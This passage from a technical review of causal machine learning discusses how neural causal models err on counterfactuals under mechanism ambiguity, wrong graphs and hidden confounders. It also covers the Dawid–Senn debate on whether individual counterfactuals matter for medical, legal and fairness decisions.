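In the second experiment, the noise interacted with the parent. They adapted a pair of mechanisms from Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman. In both, X₂ = U when X₁ is positive or zero, with U uniform between 0 and 1. When X₁ is negative, the mechanisms are

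X₂ = U − 1 (shifted) or X₂ = −U (flipped)

The shifted and flipped mechanisms produce identical data but can give different counterfactuals. For a unit with a negative X₁ and X₂ = −0.2, had X₁ been positive, X₂ would have been 0.8 under the shifted mechanism and 0.2 under the flipped one.

Causal NF's typical error was 0.158 when the shifted mechanism was true and 0.583 when the flipped one was. With a second mechanism of the same kind further down the chain, the errors were 0.147 and 1.037. Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues report that the flow consistently learned the shifted version. It does so because its design makes its output always increase with the noise. Even a perfectly trained increasing flow has a root-mean-square error of 0.58 in X₂ for units whose X₁ changes sign.

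### Wrong graphs and hidden confounders

The error caused by a missing arrow depends on the arrow's place in the graph. Let Y = X + 2Z, and suppose the analyst omits the arrow from Z to Y. If Z and X are independent, the estimated effect of X is still 1. If instead X = Z + N, where Z and N are independent with the same variance, the estimated effect doubles to 2 because it includes part of Z's influence.

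*Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) tested neural causal models of signals, cars and pedestrians in simulated traffic after training them on deliberately wrong graphs. Leaving out the influence of signals on pedestrians hardly affected accuracy, but leaving out the influence of signals on cars reduced it significantly.

An extra arrow in the causal graph is usually safer, because a network can learn to ignore it with enough data. A reversed arrow is worse, as Reuter and colleagues found with their pretrained network.

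Extra arrows in a causal graph can still mislead a search for causes. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) uses deep causal models to find which mechanisms changed when a system began to malfunction. A graph with too many arrows can explain the fault with fewer changed mechanisms than the true graph allows, so the search may identify too few. Missing arrows can rule out the true explanation and require one with more changed mechanisms.

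Two studies of simpler causal models report how large the errors become when assumptions fail. *CAFÉ* (2025), which is unrelated to the pretrained network CAFE, audits whether deleted training data still influences a model. Randomly corrupting 20% of its graph roughly doubled the error in estimated effects but left the ranking of the audited models largely intact. Fitting linear mechanisms to a nonlinear system produced four to five times the error of a flexible fit. In *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024), which estimates how image defects affect a classifier's accuracy, wrong graphs added less than 1% to the error. Both studies estimate average effects with mostly correct causal structure, so they are weak evidence about counterfactuals for individuals.

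An ignored hidden confounder can do far more harm. In the textbook example, it turned a loss of 16 points into an apparent gain of 60. In the *CausalProfiler* test that hid 60% of the variables, DCM's mean error was 0.56, compared with 0.08 on similar systems with nothing hidden. Causal NF's mean error rose from 0.55 to 2.7 trillion, but only 14 of the 500 systems produced errors above 1,000, and one of them accounts for about 92% of the average. DeCaFlow had a lower error (0.34), but it also received the hidden part of the graph.

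### Whether individual counterfactuals are needed

Some statisticians doubt that counterfactuals about individuals are worth estimating. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, consider patients who recover with probability 0.49 if treated and 0.21 if untreated. Treating everyone gives a recovery rate of 49%, and no policy based on the same information does better. A doctor needs only these two probabilities to decide whether to treat, and a trial can measure both.

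They criticize a proposal by Mueller and Pearl to judge treatments by the probability of benefit (that a patient recovers only if treated) and the probability of harm (that a patient recovers only if untreated). The trial results are consistent with any probability of benefit from 0.28 to 0.49 and any probability of harm from 0 to 0.21, but the difference between the two is always 0.28, the average effect. If a benefit and a harm count equally, knowing the two probabilities separately cannot change the decision.

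The probability of harm can change the decision if harm counts for more than benefit. Suppose a doctor gives one prevented recovery the same weight as three caused recoveries. If harm has probability 0 and benefit 0.28, the doctor should treat. If harm has probability 0.21 and benefit 0.49, the weighted harm is 0.63, which exceeds the benefit, so the doctor should not treat, and only 21% of patients recover instead of 49%. The decision then depends on the probability of harm, which no trial of these patients can determine, however large.

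Dawid and Senn find it hard to call a rule ethical if it reduces the number of recoveries. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) agrees that such a rule will generally lead to more deaths when the outcome is death, and disputes the claim that the rule matches medical ethics and legal practice. It also acknowledges that what to value is a subjective choice. A doctor who thinks that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one accepts more deaths in total, but has not made a mathematical mistake.

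Dawid and Senn also argue that unless the universe is fully deterministic, there may be no fact about how an untreated patient would have responded to treatment. Using an SCM means assuming there is such a fact, because its noise and functions determine every outcome.

The best reply is that some questions are not about what to do next. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman list legal analysis, fairness, explanation and finding root causes among the uses of counterfactuals. A court that asks whether a drug caused a particular death is asking about the past, and the drug's average effect does not answer that question. Counterfactual fairness also concerns particular people, such as a rejected loan applicant. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), however, Dawid describes the idea that algorithmic fairness needs counterfactuals as a possible danger.

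This reply shows that people ask such questions, but it doesn't make the answers testable. Explanations of software can be partly tested. If a causal model edits an x-ray to remove a disease, anyone can run the diagnostic classifier on the edited image and see whether the diagnosis changes. But no one can test whether the edited image shows how this patient's x-ray would have looked without the disease.

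For fairness and legal responsibility, a range is easier to defend than a single number. In the trial above, 49% of treated patients recover, and at least 28% of all patients would recover only if treated. The probability that the treatment caused a treated patient's recovery is therefore between 57% (0.28/0.49) and 100%. Because this whole range is above 50%, a court that applies the "more likely than not" standard could decide without assuming monotonicity, provided that the trial's patients are comparable to the person in the case. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) applies a related idea to discrimination. Its algorithm samples many causal models that fit the data and computes the fairness measure in each, which gives a posterior that depends on the prior.
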